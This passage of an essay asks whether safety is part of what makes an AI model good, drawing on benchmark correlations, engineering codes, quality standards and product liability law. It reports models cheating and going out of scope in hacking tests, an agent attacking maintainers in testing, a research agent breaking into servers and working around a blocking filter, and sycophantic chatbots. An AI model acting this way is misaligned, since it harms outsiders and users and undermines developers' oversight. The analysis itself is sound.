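If safety and performance were the same thing, models that score well on tests of ability would also score well on tests of safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checks whether they do, in three steps. The title refers to presenting an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

They began by collecting the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then reduced each model's scores to a single number:

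$$\text{Capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

Here $i$ is a model, and $B$ is the table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, rescaled so that every column has mean 0 and variance 1. $PC_1$, the first principal component, is a set of weights, one for each test, chosen so that the weighted totals spread the models out as much as possible. For the 26 chat models in the main analysis, the weighted total captured about 71% of the variation in the scores.

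Finally, they ranked the models by this number and by their score on each safety test, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
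|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It doesn't repeat common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer a user favours | −66.8% |

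Some tests that developers call safety tests mostly measured ability and others did not, which resembles the pattern in AISI's results. ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what is right, which is a skill, while the last two tests measure what a model tends to do. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measuring, because intuitions about which tests would track ability had proved unreliable.

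Two things can be highly correlated without being the same. Among schoolchildren, shoe size goes up with reading ability because both go up with age. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions may be safer for people who trust its answers, even if it improved only because its developer trained a bigger model. But the correlation does undermine the developer's claim to have done special work on safety.

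The negative correlations aren't evidence of independence either. Ren and colleagues count −66.8% as low, in the sense that nobody could pass off a gain in ability as a gain on that test. But the correlation is strongly negative, because the more capable models flattered their users more. This is a better reason to score safety separately than independence would be, since someone who looked only at ability would have chosen the models that flattered users more.

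Whether safety and performance separate can also depend on the scoring rule. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Ren and colleagues found that calibration had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy when they measured calibration error alone, and a 95.5% correlation when they used the Brier score, a popular measure that combines calibration error with another component. Calibration in the same models could therefore seem nearly independent of accuracy or nearly identical to it. Like AISI's completion rate, the Brier score mixes two things.

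These were chat models from 2024 or earlier, and most of the tests had them answer questions, whereas agents now act on computers for hours. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, covers a related question in newer models. AISI used another language model to search the records of its hacking tests for attempts to go out of scope or break an explicit rule. Every model made such attempts, but AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to make more or fewer of them. It concludes that how developers train a model substantially shapes this behaviour. The study doesn't repeat Ren's, and its rates are minimums because the language model checking the records may have missed some cases. But it counts attempts instead of successes, so it is better evidence that disposition and skill can vary separately in agents.

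AISI adds that the consequences of cheating could get worse even if the rate stayed the same, because more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. A report that gave only the rate would not show this change.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects the assumption made so far that a model has a level of safety to report. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from a scam, because the harmful part may be a link that the sender adds later. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly sit outside the model, such as in email filters.

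Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, made a similar argument in 2024 while opposing a California bill to regulate large models. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its manufacturer can't make it safe for every use. Ng concluded that governments should regulate applications, because safety is a property of the application and not of the technology inside it.

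This argument is convincing for misuse, the first of the two dangers in OpenAI's list, but less convincing for the second, in which the model does something nobody asked for. Even Ng's motor has some safety properties of its own. If it catches fire whenever it runs for an hour, it will do so in both the blender and the dialysis machine, and both manufacturers will blame the motor's maker.

OpenAI's workplace tests show how much the model and the setting each contribute to safety. OpenAI gave its models jobs in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted how often something went wrong, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions on when the model should stop and ask the user for approval.

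| Share of tasks with a misaligned outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The Sol column supports the context view, because the policy cut Sol's rate by more than half without changing the model. In the top row, where neither model had the policy, Sol's rate was more than five times Astra's. That difference came from the models, which supports the critics. The numbers come from OpenAI, which made the tasks deliberately difficult, so they don't measure how often either model goes wrong in a real office.

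A defender of the context view could point out that these rates don't carry over well to other settings. Sol did worse than Astra in the office and on the planted targets but completed fewer attacks in AISI's simulation. Even one model's rate of attempts varies widely between tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's tests, compared with the 55.4% that OpenAI found on its hardest problems, though AISI and OpenAI define the behaviour differently.

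A disposition can be real even if it doesn't show in every situation. A wine glass wrapped in wool is still fragile, because it would break if someone dropped it without the wool. Similarly, we can say that Sol tends to attack nearby equipment when its assigned problem is too hard and its safeguards are off. The tendency belongs to the model, and those circumstances are part of its description. A company that puts Sol into a new product takes on this tendency, whether or not it ever appears there.

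An evaluator needs to report on both the model and the setting. One way to report on the setting is a safety case, which AISI describes as a structured argument that a system is safe within a particular training or deployment context. The developer can reuse what it knows about the model's dispositions in the next safety case, but not the conclusion.

### Whether separation makes safety optional

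People who hold the constitutive view raise a serious objection to judging safety separately. They argue that once "good" means only "good at the task", safety becomes an extra, and companies drop extras when money or time runs short. The AI researcher Stuart Russell rejects the separation partly for this reason and compares it to treating bridges that stay up as a special branch of bridge-building.

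Leveson's accident reports give the charge some support. When budgets are tight, she writes, system safety is often among the first things managers cut, because they assume it is among the least critical parts of the project. In 1999 a rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit after an engineer entered a wrong number in the flight software and nobody caught it. The office in charge of the rocket had halved its support for monitoring software development and testing since 1994 because it had decided the software was mature and stable.

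However, a company could define a good model as a safe one and still launch it too early, so it isn't clear that a different use of the word "good" would have saved those budgets. Dulac and colleagues observe that organisations often declare safety to be their first priority and then act otherwise. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up, NASA gave shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a Space Station launch, which showed them that the launch date was the real priority, whatever management said about safety. Dulac and colleagues think people will not always put safety first when it conflicts with other goals unless safeguards require them to.

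Evaluators can also judge safety separately and still insist on it. A mechanic tests a car's brakes separately from its engine, and if the brakes fail, the car stays off the road however well the engine runs. The separate test protects the driver, because a single overall grade might let a superb engine make up for poor brakes. OpenAI followed the same pattern when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, but it set that standard itself and could have lowered it, whereas a garage can't decide how well brakes must work.

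The charge is stronger when it concerns publicity, because a company with two marks to report can advertise the better one. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes OpenAI's launch announcement for including flattering comparisons with Sol but omitting the independent findings about simulated attacks, which appeared only in the accompanying system card. Socket sells security products, so it has an interest in such warnings, but the complaint is fair. Most customers read the announcement, and few will search a long technical document for an unfavorable result.

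Defenders of the separate-dimension view therefore need to add two rules to their view. Someone other than the developer should set the minimum for safety, and anyone who publishes a system's performance mark should have to publish its safety mark beside it. A developer would then gain little by treating safety as optional. Without these rules, the constitutive view at least makes it harder to boast about a dangerous system, because its developer couldn't honestly call it good.

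## Check the verdict against engineering codes and quality standards

Russell appeals to older branches of engineering when he compares AI with bridge-building. Engineers in those fields have had much longer than AI developers to decide whether safety is part of good work, and they have written many of their answers into professional codes and quality standards. We can check how far those answers support him.

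### Bridges that don't fall down

The comparison comes from a slide in *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017). Russell asks whether we can change how AI researchers define their field, and notes that a civil engineer says "I design bridges", not "I design bridges that don't fall down". The engineer leaves out the last four words because people expect a bridge to stay up. Russell seems to mean that in a mature field of AI, researchers wouldn't think of safety as an extra either.

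However, staying up is an easy case, because even a selfish driver wants that. A collapse kills people, but it also leaves a bridge nobody can cross. The research agent's break-in, by contrast, gave the economist exactly the figure she wanted.

Bridges can also be dangerous without falling down. Hansson's *Safe Design*, in *Technology and Normativity* (van de Poel and Kroes, 2006), mentions people who climb the arches, dive off the bridge or throw things at passing ships, and dark corners that criminals use. Designers traditionally aren't responsible for most of these dangers, and Hansson leaves open whether they should be. A designer can often fix problems that users can't, but she can't foresee everything people will do. So even in Russell's own example, "good bridge" seems to include some kinds of safety and leave out others.

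The economist never chose to break in, so the break-in isn't much like throwing stones from a bridge. Suppose instead that a bridge carries traffic perfectly but drops lumps of concrete on the boats below. Drivers might cross it for years without noticing, but hardly anyone would call it a good bridge. This is a closer analogy for the research agent than a bridge that collapses, and it supports the constitutive view.

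Bridge designers measure safety separately. A safety factor is the greatest load a structure can bear without failing, divided by the greatest load it is expected to carry. With a safety factor of 2, a bridge expected to carry at most 40 tonnes must be able to bear 80. The designer can report that number next to the bridge's length and cost, and still think the bridge is bad if the number is too low.

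### Whether the AI comes first

Russell made a fuller argument in *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), a talk published by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. He calls the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap, because it suggests that somebody hands us an AI system and we then have to make it safe. He compares this to an alien spaceship landing on Earth and people trying to make whatever is inside it safe. He would rather developers build systems from parts they understand, so that they can analyse the whole system as engineers analyse an aeroplane or a nuclear power plant. He sees this as a job for AI researchers in general, not only safety specialists.

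This is sound advice about when to think about safety, but it doesn't define "good". Car designers must also consider fuel economy from the start, because they can do little about it later, yet a fast car that burns a lot of fuel is still fast. Someone who holds the separate-dimension view can accept everything Russell says about design and still give the finished system a separate mark for safety.

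Russell adds that if developers do their job right, "we don't have to do any testing", because the system will be safe by construction. Hansson's account of engineering practice gives reason to doubt this. Engineers prefer to remove a hazard, for example by using fireproof materials, rather than contain it, but they also add protection in case something goes wrong. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship and a calculation that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. He thinks a good engineer would keep the lifeboats, because the calculation might be wrong. Russell seems to accept this in practice, since he suggests later in the talk that regulators might require an off switch as a backup.

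For regulation, Russell proposes red lines, which are a few clearly unacceptable kinds of behaviour. Developers would have to show in advance that their systems will not engage in them. He doesn't ask for proof that a system is safe in general, because he says "safe" is too general to define and depends on context and culture. One of his red lines is breaking into other computer systems, so the research agent would fail. Red lines fit the threshold view better than the constitutive view, and defenders of the context view would share the point about context that leads Russell to them.

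### Jet engines and regulation

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, starts from much the same premise but argues against regulating AI now. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, given when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he says airliners became very safe through decades of fine-tuning and careful engineering. Anyone can imagine ways for a turbojet to explode, he says, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. He expects AI to become safe in the same way, and proposes hard-wiring objectives into a system so that "by construction" it can't produce an output that violates them.

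*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun comparing worrying today about the alignment of superhuman AI to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. According to Gizmodo, he told the *Financial Times* that regulating AI now would be like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them.

Russell and LeCun agree that safety is part of what makes a machine good, and that developers should design it in as part of ordinary engineering. They support different policies mainly because they disagree about what AI will be like and how bad its failures could be. Russell thinks that AI companies have chosen a technology that nobody can make confident statements about, and that people could permanently lose power to more capable systems. If he is right, it would be reckless to wait and learn from accidents, so developers should have to prove certain things first. LeCun thinks that nobody has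 a credible design for superhuman AI yet, and that mistakes along the way may hurt some people but won't wipe out humanity. If he is right, rules written now would apply to imaginary machines, and engineers can improve safety as they go.

The history of aviation supports LeCun's policy less than he suggests. TIME's editors added a note to his interview saying that the trial and error behind today's level of safety resulted in thousands of passenger deaths. Aviation has also had regulators for most of its history, and LeCun sometimes acknowledges their role. In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of a conference session, he compares the risk from future AI to that of aeroplanes, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe. His comparison with 1920, when there were no turbojets to inspect, is about superhuman AI. But research agents already exist, and some have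 got into other people's servers.

### What engineers owe the public

The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) begins its code of ethics by telling engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Engineers must notify their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if their judgment is overruled in a way that endangers life or property. IEEE, a professional body for electrical and computer engineers, also uses the word "paramount" and requires its members to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public or the environment.

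The Association for Computing Machinery's 2018 code of ethics tells members to avoid harm, but accepts that some intentional harm may be ethically justified. It also tells them to take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning systems. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they should either reassess it frequently or not deploy it. The code has separate principles for avoiding harm and for doing high-quality work, so it leaves open whether harmful work can be of high quality.

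Engineering codes require engineers to put public safety first, but it doesn't follow that an unsafe product is a bad product, because the codes apply to people rather than products. Krist Vaesen, another contributor to van de Poel and Kroes's collection, distinguishes norms about what engineers ought to do from norms about what artefacts ought to be or do. An old car that won't start is a poor means of transport, but its designer did nothing wrong, because nobody knows how to design a car that never wears out. An engineer can also do her job badly and still produce a good bridge, if she skips the load calculations and gets lucky.

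We need another premise to get from the engineer to the product. One candidate is that a product is bad if a good engineer would have refused to release it because of what it is likely to do to people in ordinary use. The premise has to specify the reason for refusing because a good engineer would also refuse to release a bridge design she had stolen from a competitor, and the theft doesn't make the bridge any worse. On this premise, the research agent would be a bad product if a good engineer who knew about the break-ins would have held it back.

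The narrower premise is plausible, but someone who rejects the constitutive view has no reason to grant it. It includes reasons not to harm outsiders in the standards for a good research agent, a step Franssen would not accept as a general rule. The codes show that engineers recognise a duty to outsiders, but not that fulfilling this duty is part of what makes a product good. An engineer could follow all three codes, block the agent's release, and still report that it was excellent at research.

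Vaesen points out that we also set norms for products directly. A car must meet emission limits and pass crash tests before anyone can sell it, and inspectors examine the car rather than its designer's conduct. Quality standards set similar norms for software, though most are voluntary.

### Where safety sits in software quality

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, publish a general model of software quality called ISO/IEC 25010. The 2023 edition lists nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a guide for software architects, defines safety as how well a product avoids harming people, the environment, property, software or businesses "in a specified context of use".

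The model therefore lists safety separately from performance efficiency. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because performance efficiency means performance relative to the resources used, such as time and computing power. How well the research agent finds correct figures comes under functional suitability. But the model lists safety separately from functional suitability too, so an evaluator could rate the agent high on functional suitability and low on safety.

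Both ratings would measure its quality, so the model supports the constitutive view on what quality includes and the separate-dimension view on how to report it. The definition of safety also supports the context view, because it refers to a specified context of use. The model gives little support to the threshold view, because it treats safety as a matter of degree and sets no minimum.

ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2023), usually called 25059, adapts the general model to AI systems. Published in June 2023, it extends the 2011 edition of 25010, whose product model had no separate characteristic for safety. The 2011 edition dealt with harm in a second model, "quality in use", which covers what happens when people use the product. An evaluator who uses only 25059 will therefore not find safety listed as a product characteristic, but will find several additions related to it.

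| Addition | What a high rating means | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| User controllability | A user can intervene appropriately and in time | Usability, now "interaction capability" |
| Intervenability | An operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or a hazard | Security |
| Robustness | The system keeps its level of correctness under any circumstances | Reliability |
| Societal and ethical risk mitigation | The system reduces potential risks to society | Quality in use |

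The two kinds of control match the distinction raised by the economist's stop command. User controllability lets her end a search she no longer wants. It belongs with the features that make a product easy to use, which fits the argument that a good instrument responds to its user. Intervenability is for preventing harm, and ISO/IEC say it depends mainly on being able to observe the system's state and move it from an unsafe state to a safe one. A developer who can shut down the agent when it enters somebody's server has this second kind of control even if the economist doesn't.

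Robustness and safety are different properties that are easy to confuse. An agent that returned the correct figure whatever obstacles it met would be very robust, but if one of those obstacles was a server's access controls, its robustness would be part of what made it unsafe.

If the current draft is adopted, the second edition of the AI quality model will add safety to its list of product characteristics. CEN's *Software engineering* (2025), the European version of the draft, divides safety into five parts: operational constraint, risk identification, fail safe, hazard warning and safe integration. The draft also follows the 2023 edition of the general model and adds a model for the quality of AI services. Voting ran from December 2025 to March 2026. In mid-2026 ISO still listed the document as a draft with voting closed, whereas arc42 calls it a final draft, which is a later stage. The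 text could use another edit, since a note under the definition of "control" is about social sustainability and seems to belong to a different entry.

The committee has added environmental sustainability to the draft under performance efficiency, which complicates the separation between performance and harm. Pollution mostly affects people who never use the product, so the committee has counted at least one effect on outsiders as part of performance, even in this narrow sense of the word.

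ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, covers control in more detail. It defines controllability as a property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in how the system functions. In the CEN draft, which refers to TS 8200, a controller is an "authorized human or another external agent". TS 8200's definition is therefore close to the one used here, except that the controller may be a machine. TS 8200 also covers how people take control from a system and what doing so requires of them. It helps an evaluator test for controllability, whichever view she holds, but it doesn't establish that an AI system without controllability is a bad one.

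### Trustworthy is not the same as good

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, in January 2023. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST adopts a definition of a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment.

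NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, because nobody should trust a system that doesn't work. But it also describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristic, so the research agent's accuracy can't make up for its break-ins. If a system presents unacceptable risks, NIST advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying it until they can manage those risks.

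That advice sets a threshold for using a system. NIST also tells organisations to balance the characteristics according to the setting, as the context view would recommend. However, neither piece of advice determines whether the agent is *good*. We can call a burglar good at opening safes without trusting him, and the economist can likewise call her agent a good researcher even though she shouldn't trust it with an internet connection.

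### Keeping protection apart from the main job

Functional safety, a branch of engineering with its own standards, gives the separate-dimension view its strongest support. IEC 61508, the main international standard, defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. For example, a steam boiler's main function is to produce steam, but a separate device may shut off the burner when the pressure gets too high. Engineers judge that device by whether it acts when needed, not by how much steam the boiler produces.

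They can work out how reliable the device has to be with a simple multiplication:

$$\text{rate of harm} = \text{rate of dangerous events} \times \text{chance that the protection fails}$$

Suppose the boiler's ordinary controls let the pressure rise too high once every ten years, and its owner can tolerate one explosion every 5,000 years. The cut-off may then fail no more than once in every 500 times it has to act. For protection that seldom has to act, IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels:

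| Safety integrity level | Permitted chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The boiler's cut-off needs level 2. Below that level, the owner shouldn't run the boiler, however well it makes steam. The mechanic applies a similar threshold to a car's brakes. Keeping the cut-off separate from the ordinary controls also means a fault in those controls needn't disable it. This partly addresses Leveson's concern about backups that share a design with the system they protect.

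A developer could protect other people's servers from the research agent in the same way, with a filter that blocks suspicious requests. If the agent tries to break in once every 200 runs and the filter misses one attempt in 500, about one break-in would get through every 100,000 runs.

That estimate is probably too optimistic because an agent, unlike steam pressure, can look for ways around a safeguard. An agent blocked by a filter may try another route, as the agent in the Medicare case did when it turned to the statistics portal after failing to get data elsewhere. If so, the filter's record against ordinary attempts is weak evidence of how it will perform against an agent that keeps trying, and the chance of failure may rise as the agent gets better at research. The developer then can't treat the filter and the agent's main function as independent, even though they are separate pieces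 of software.

Even if the filter worked, it would make the product safer without changing the model, so an evaluator has to say whether she is judging the model alone or the model with the filter.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, covers ordinary software that protects people from AI-controlled equipment, much as the filter does. It also covers AI inside the protective function, where the separation is harder to maintain. For example, a program might watch the road and apply a car's emergency brake when it sees a pedestrian. Its job is to prevent harm, so each pedestrian it misses counts against both its performance and its safety.

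## Check the verdict against the law on defective products

Unlike most quality standards, the law on defective products is mandatory. Under sales law, a buyer can complain that a product isn't as good as the seller led her to expect. Under product liability law, an injured person, even one who didn't buy the product, can complain that it wasn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. British sales law treats safety as part of quality, whereas EU law keeps the two complaints clearly separate.

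### Safety as an aspect of quality

Under section 9 of the UK's *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, goods that a trader sells to a consumer must be of satisfactory quality, meaning that they meet the standard a reasonable person would consider satisfactory. The section lists five aspects of quality that count "in appropriate cases": fitness for all the purposes for which traders usually supply such goods, appearance and finish, freedom from minor defects, safety, and durability. The Act's official notes add that this list is only indicative. Hansson similarly thinks that our criteria for a good camera are never complete.

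A camera that takes good pictures but burns its owner's hand would almost certainly fail this test. The Act therefore supports the constitutive view better than most engineering codes do, because it concerns the product's quality rather than its designer's conduct. Section 9 also does not limit "safety" to the buyer's own safety, though only the buyer can enforce the contract.

However, "satisfactory quality" isn't quite the same as "good of its kind". Hansson's overpriced hammer is still a good hammer, but a court applying section 9 may take the price into account. The rule also doesn't cover a fault that the seller specifically pointed out before the sale. A customer whose developer told her that its agent sometimes breaks into servers can't complain about the break-ins under this rule, but the warning doesn't make the agent better.

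Section 9 covers physical goods. Section 34 has a similar list for digital content, which also includes safety. It is less clear whether an agent that runs on its developer's computers counts as digital content or as a service.

### Two separate complaints in EU law

The EU's 2019 directive on digital content requires software to match the contract and to have the qualities and performance that consumers can reasonably expect from software of that type. It mentions functionality, compatibility, accessibility, continuity and security, but not safety.

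Injuries come under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. Whether a product is defective under this directive depends on its safety and not on its fitness for use, which matches the separate-dimension view. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* quotes the German justice ministry's explanation that product liability isn't about a product that fails to work properly. In the article's example, bad career advice from a language model isn't covered, but an injury caused by a faulty self-driving system is.

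The Directive protects anyone who suffers a kind of damage it covers, whether or not they bought the product. Bystanders therefore have a claim of their own, which they lack under Franssen's account of a user's reasons. But the Directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for work.

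These limits leave out much of the harm discussed so far. The statistics agency can't claim for the break-in, because only natural persons can. The woman who lost her place on the gym's waitlist suffered none of the listed kinds of damage. The lonely man might have a claim if the chatbot's advice made him ill. Legislators also limit compensation for practical reasons, so the lack of a claim doesn't show that the agents in the first two cases behaved acceptably. For example, the European Parliament and Council excluded data used for work partly to avoid too many lawsuits.

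A warning before the sale may defeat a buyer's complaint under section 9, but under the Directive a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong.

### What the Directive means for AI

The Directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. The developer counts as the manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

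Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than "a person is entitled to expect" or than EU or national law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and several that the article names are especially relevant to AI.

One factor in whether a product is defective is its ability to learn or acquire new features after release. The European Parliament and Council explain that people can legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour therefore remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. However, the manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, unless national law removes this defence. It isn't clear how a court should apply both rules to a trained model. A developer might argue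 that nobody could have predicted a particular break-in, while the injured person might reply that everyone in the field knows models do unexpected things.

The law also considers how long the manufacturer keeps control of the product. A company that sells a drill can usually defend itself by showing that the fault probably appeared after the drill left the factory. An AI company can't use this defense if the fault comes from software within its control, and it keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. Control here means the power to change the product, which is different from the power to stop it while it is running.

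Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The Directive's examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. So if the maker of the writing assistant knew that lonely people confided in the product, it couldn't defend itself just by saying that the product was for letters.

If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm's is, courts must take into account any failure to prevent it. This also applies to the program that brakes for pedestrians, so its performance and safety are the same thing in law as well as in engineering.

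An injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if the technology makes this excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the link once she shows that it is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the model works inside.

The Directive may be harder to apply to a chatbot's words, because it doesn't treat information as a product. In the *Krone* case of 2021, decided under the previous directive, a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and one reader had a skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be software giving information, and a court would have to decide whether the software or the information caused the injury.

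### When the Directive applies

The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to pass laws implementing it. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. But if a developer substantially modifies an AI system after that date, through an update or the system's continued learning, the modified version counts as a new product.

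Many EU countries were slow to write the Directive into national law. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reports that two months before the deadline, only Hungary and Croatia had finished, 12 countries had started, and the remaining 13 had made no significant progress. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), Germany published its act on 27 October. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Ireland hadn't published a draft by early December, though its government said it would meet the deadline. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

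Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which still applies in Great Britain, a product is defective if it is not as safe as "persons generally are entitled to expect". The Law Commission's *Product liability*, a consultation that runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, proposes to count software and AI systems as products and to give courts a clearer framework for deciding what is defective.

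### Two American tests for a bad design

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the older one, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential summaries of the law, set out this test in 1965, and its example uses the words "good" and "bad". Good whiskey isn't unreasonably dangerous merely because it makes some people drunk, but bad whiskey that contains a dangerous amount of fusel oil, an impurity, is.

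Drinkers know that alcohol can make them drunk and accept this when they buy it, but they don't know about the fusel oil. The research agent's break-ins seem more like the fusel oil, at least until users learn to expect them.

The second test, usually called risk-utility, compares the design with a safer one. Under the institute's 1998 version, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. California has used both tests since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). In its risk-utility test, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

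In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the first test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Drivers know that a car shouldn't explode while idling at a stoplight. Few jurors have a comparable idea of how an AI agent should choose among thousands of actions, so the risk-utility test may matter more for AI.

### An agent with and without an approval step

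Suppose a household agent can switch on appliances while the owner is out. It turns on a heating appliance, such as an oven, 500 times a year. One in a million of these uses starts a fire, which causes an average of $300,000 in injury and damage. An injured neighbour argues that the agent should have asked the owner first.

A common way to make the comparison comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a negligence case about a barge. Applied to the approval step, it says that the step is worth requiring if

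$$B < (p_0 - p_1) \times L$$

where $B$ is the yearly burden of the step for each household, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the yearly chances of a fire without it and with it, and $L$ is the average loss from a fire.

Without the approval step, the chance of a fire is 500 in a million, or 0.0005 a year. If owners catch 80% of the dangerous requests, the chance falls to 0.0001. The step therefore prevents 0.0004 × 300,000 = 120 dollars of expected harm a year. If each approval takes six seconds, 500 of them take 50 minutes, which costs 20 dollars at 24 dollars an hour. If programming and late dinners add another 20 dollars, the burden is 40 dollars. That is less than the harm prevented, so by this test the design without approval is defective.

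A different design might require approval before every action, including dimming the lights. With 20,000 actions a year, the approvals would take over 33 hours.

| Design | Expected harm (dollars a year) | Burden (dollars a year) | Total (dollars a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Approval before heating anything | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Approval before every action | 30 | 820 | 850 |

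The last row is generous, because it assumes that owners would go on reading every request. The law wouldn't require this design.

The result also depends on whose losses count. If the owner bore only a quarter of the cost of each fire, the step would save her 30 dollars and cost her 40, so she would have no selfish reason to want it. Courts applying the risk-utility test count the neighbour's losses too. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court held that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers, because bystanders have no chance to inspect the product. Judges have therefore accepted the moral premise behind the argument from harm to others, at least for deciding who pays.

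But the calculation doesn't support every part of the constitutive view. It allows some danger if the product is useful enough, and it gives a design that passes no further credit for being safer. This makes it closest to the threshold view, with a minimum level of safety that depends on how useful the product is.

The law is also less strict than the account of misfunction, under which an unwanted side effect counts against a product once comparable products avoid it. Under the Directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. Mondaq's *No Duty To Innovate* describes a case in which patients said the drug company Gilead had delayed a safer HIV drug to protect its profits. They didn't claim that the drug they took was defective, and the California Supreme Court held that Gilead had no duty to release the other drug sooner.

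### Whether a chatbot is a product

American courts can apply these tests to a chatbot only if it is a product, not a service. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the maker of a role-playing chatbot, along with Google, over her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead. According to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, the judge rejected the companies' argument that the chatbot was a service, because the claims arose from features such as the lack of age checks, not from the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

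Lawyers have read the ruling differently. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court determined that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The first reading is closer to what the judge wrote, but she treated the chatbot as a product only for claims about design features, and she did so before anyone had tested the evidence. The case settled, so no court decided whether the chatbot was defective.

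OpenAI faces a larger group of cases, twelve lawsuits over ChatGPT that a San Francisco court coordinated in February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion to coordinate them, which described eight of the cases, including five over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. National Law Review reports that the plaintiffs object to a "sycophantic design" that makes ChatGPT tell vulnerable users what they want to hear, and that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings.

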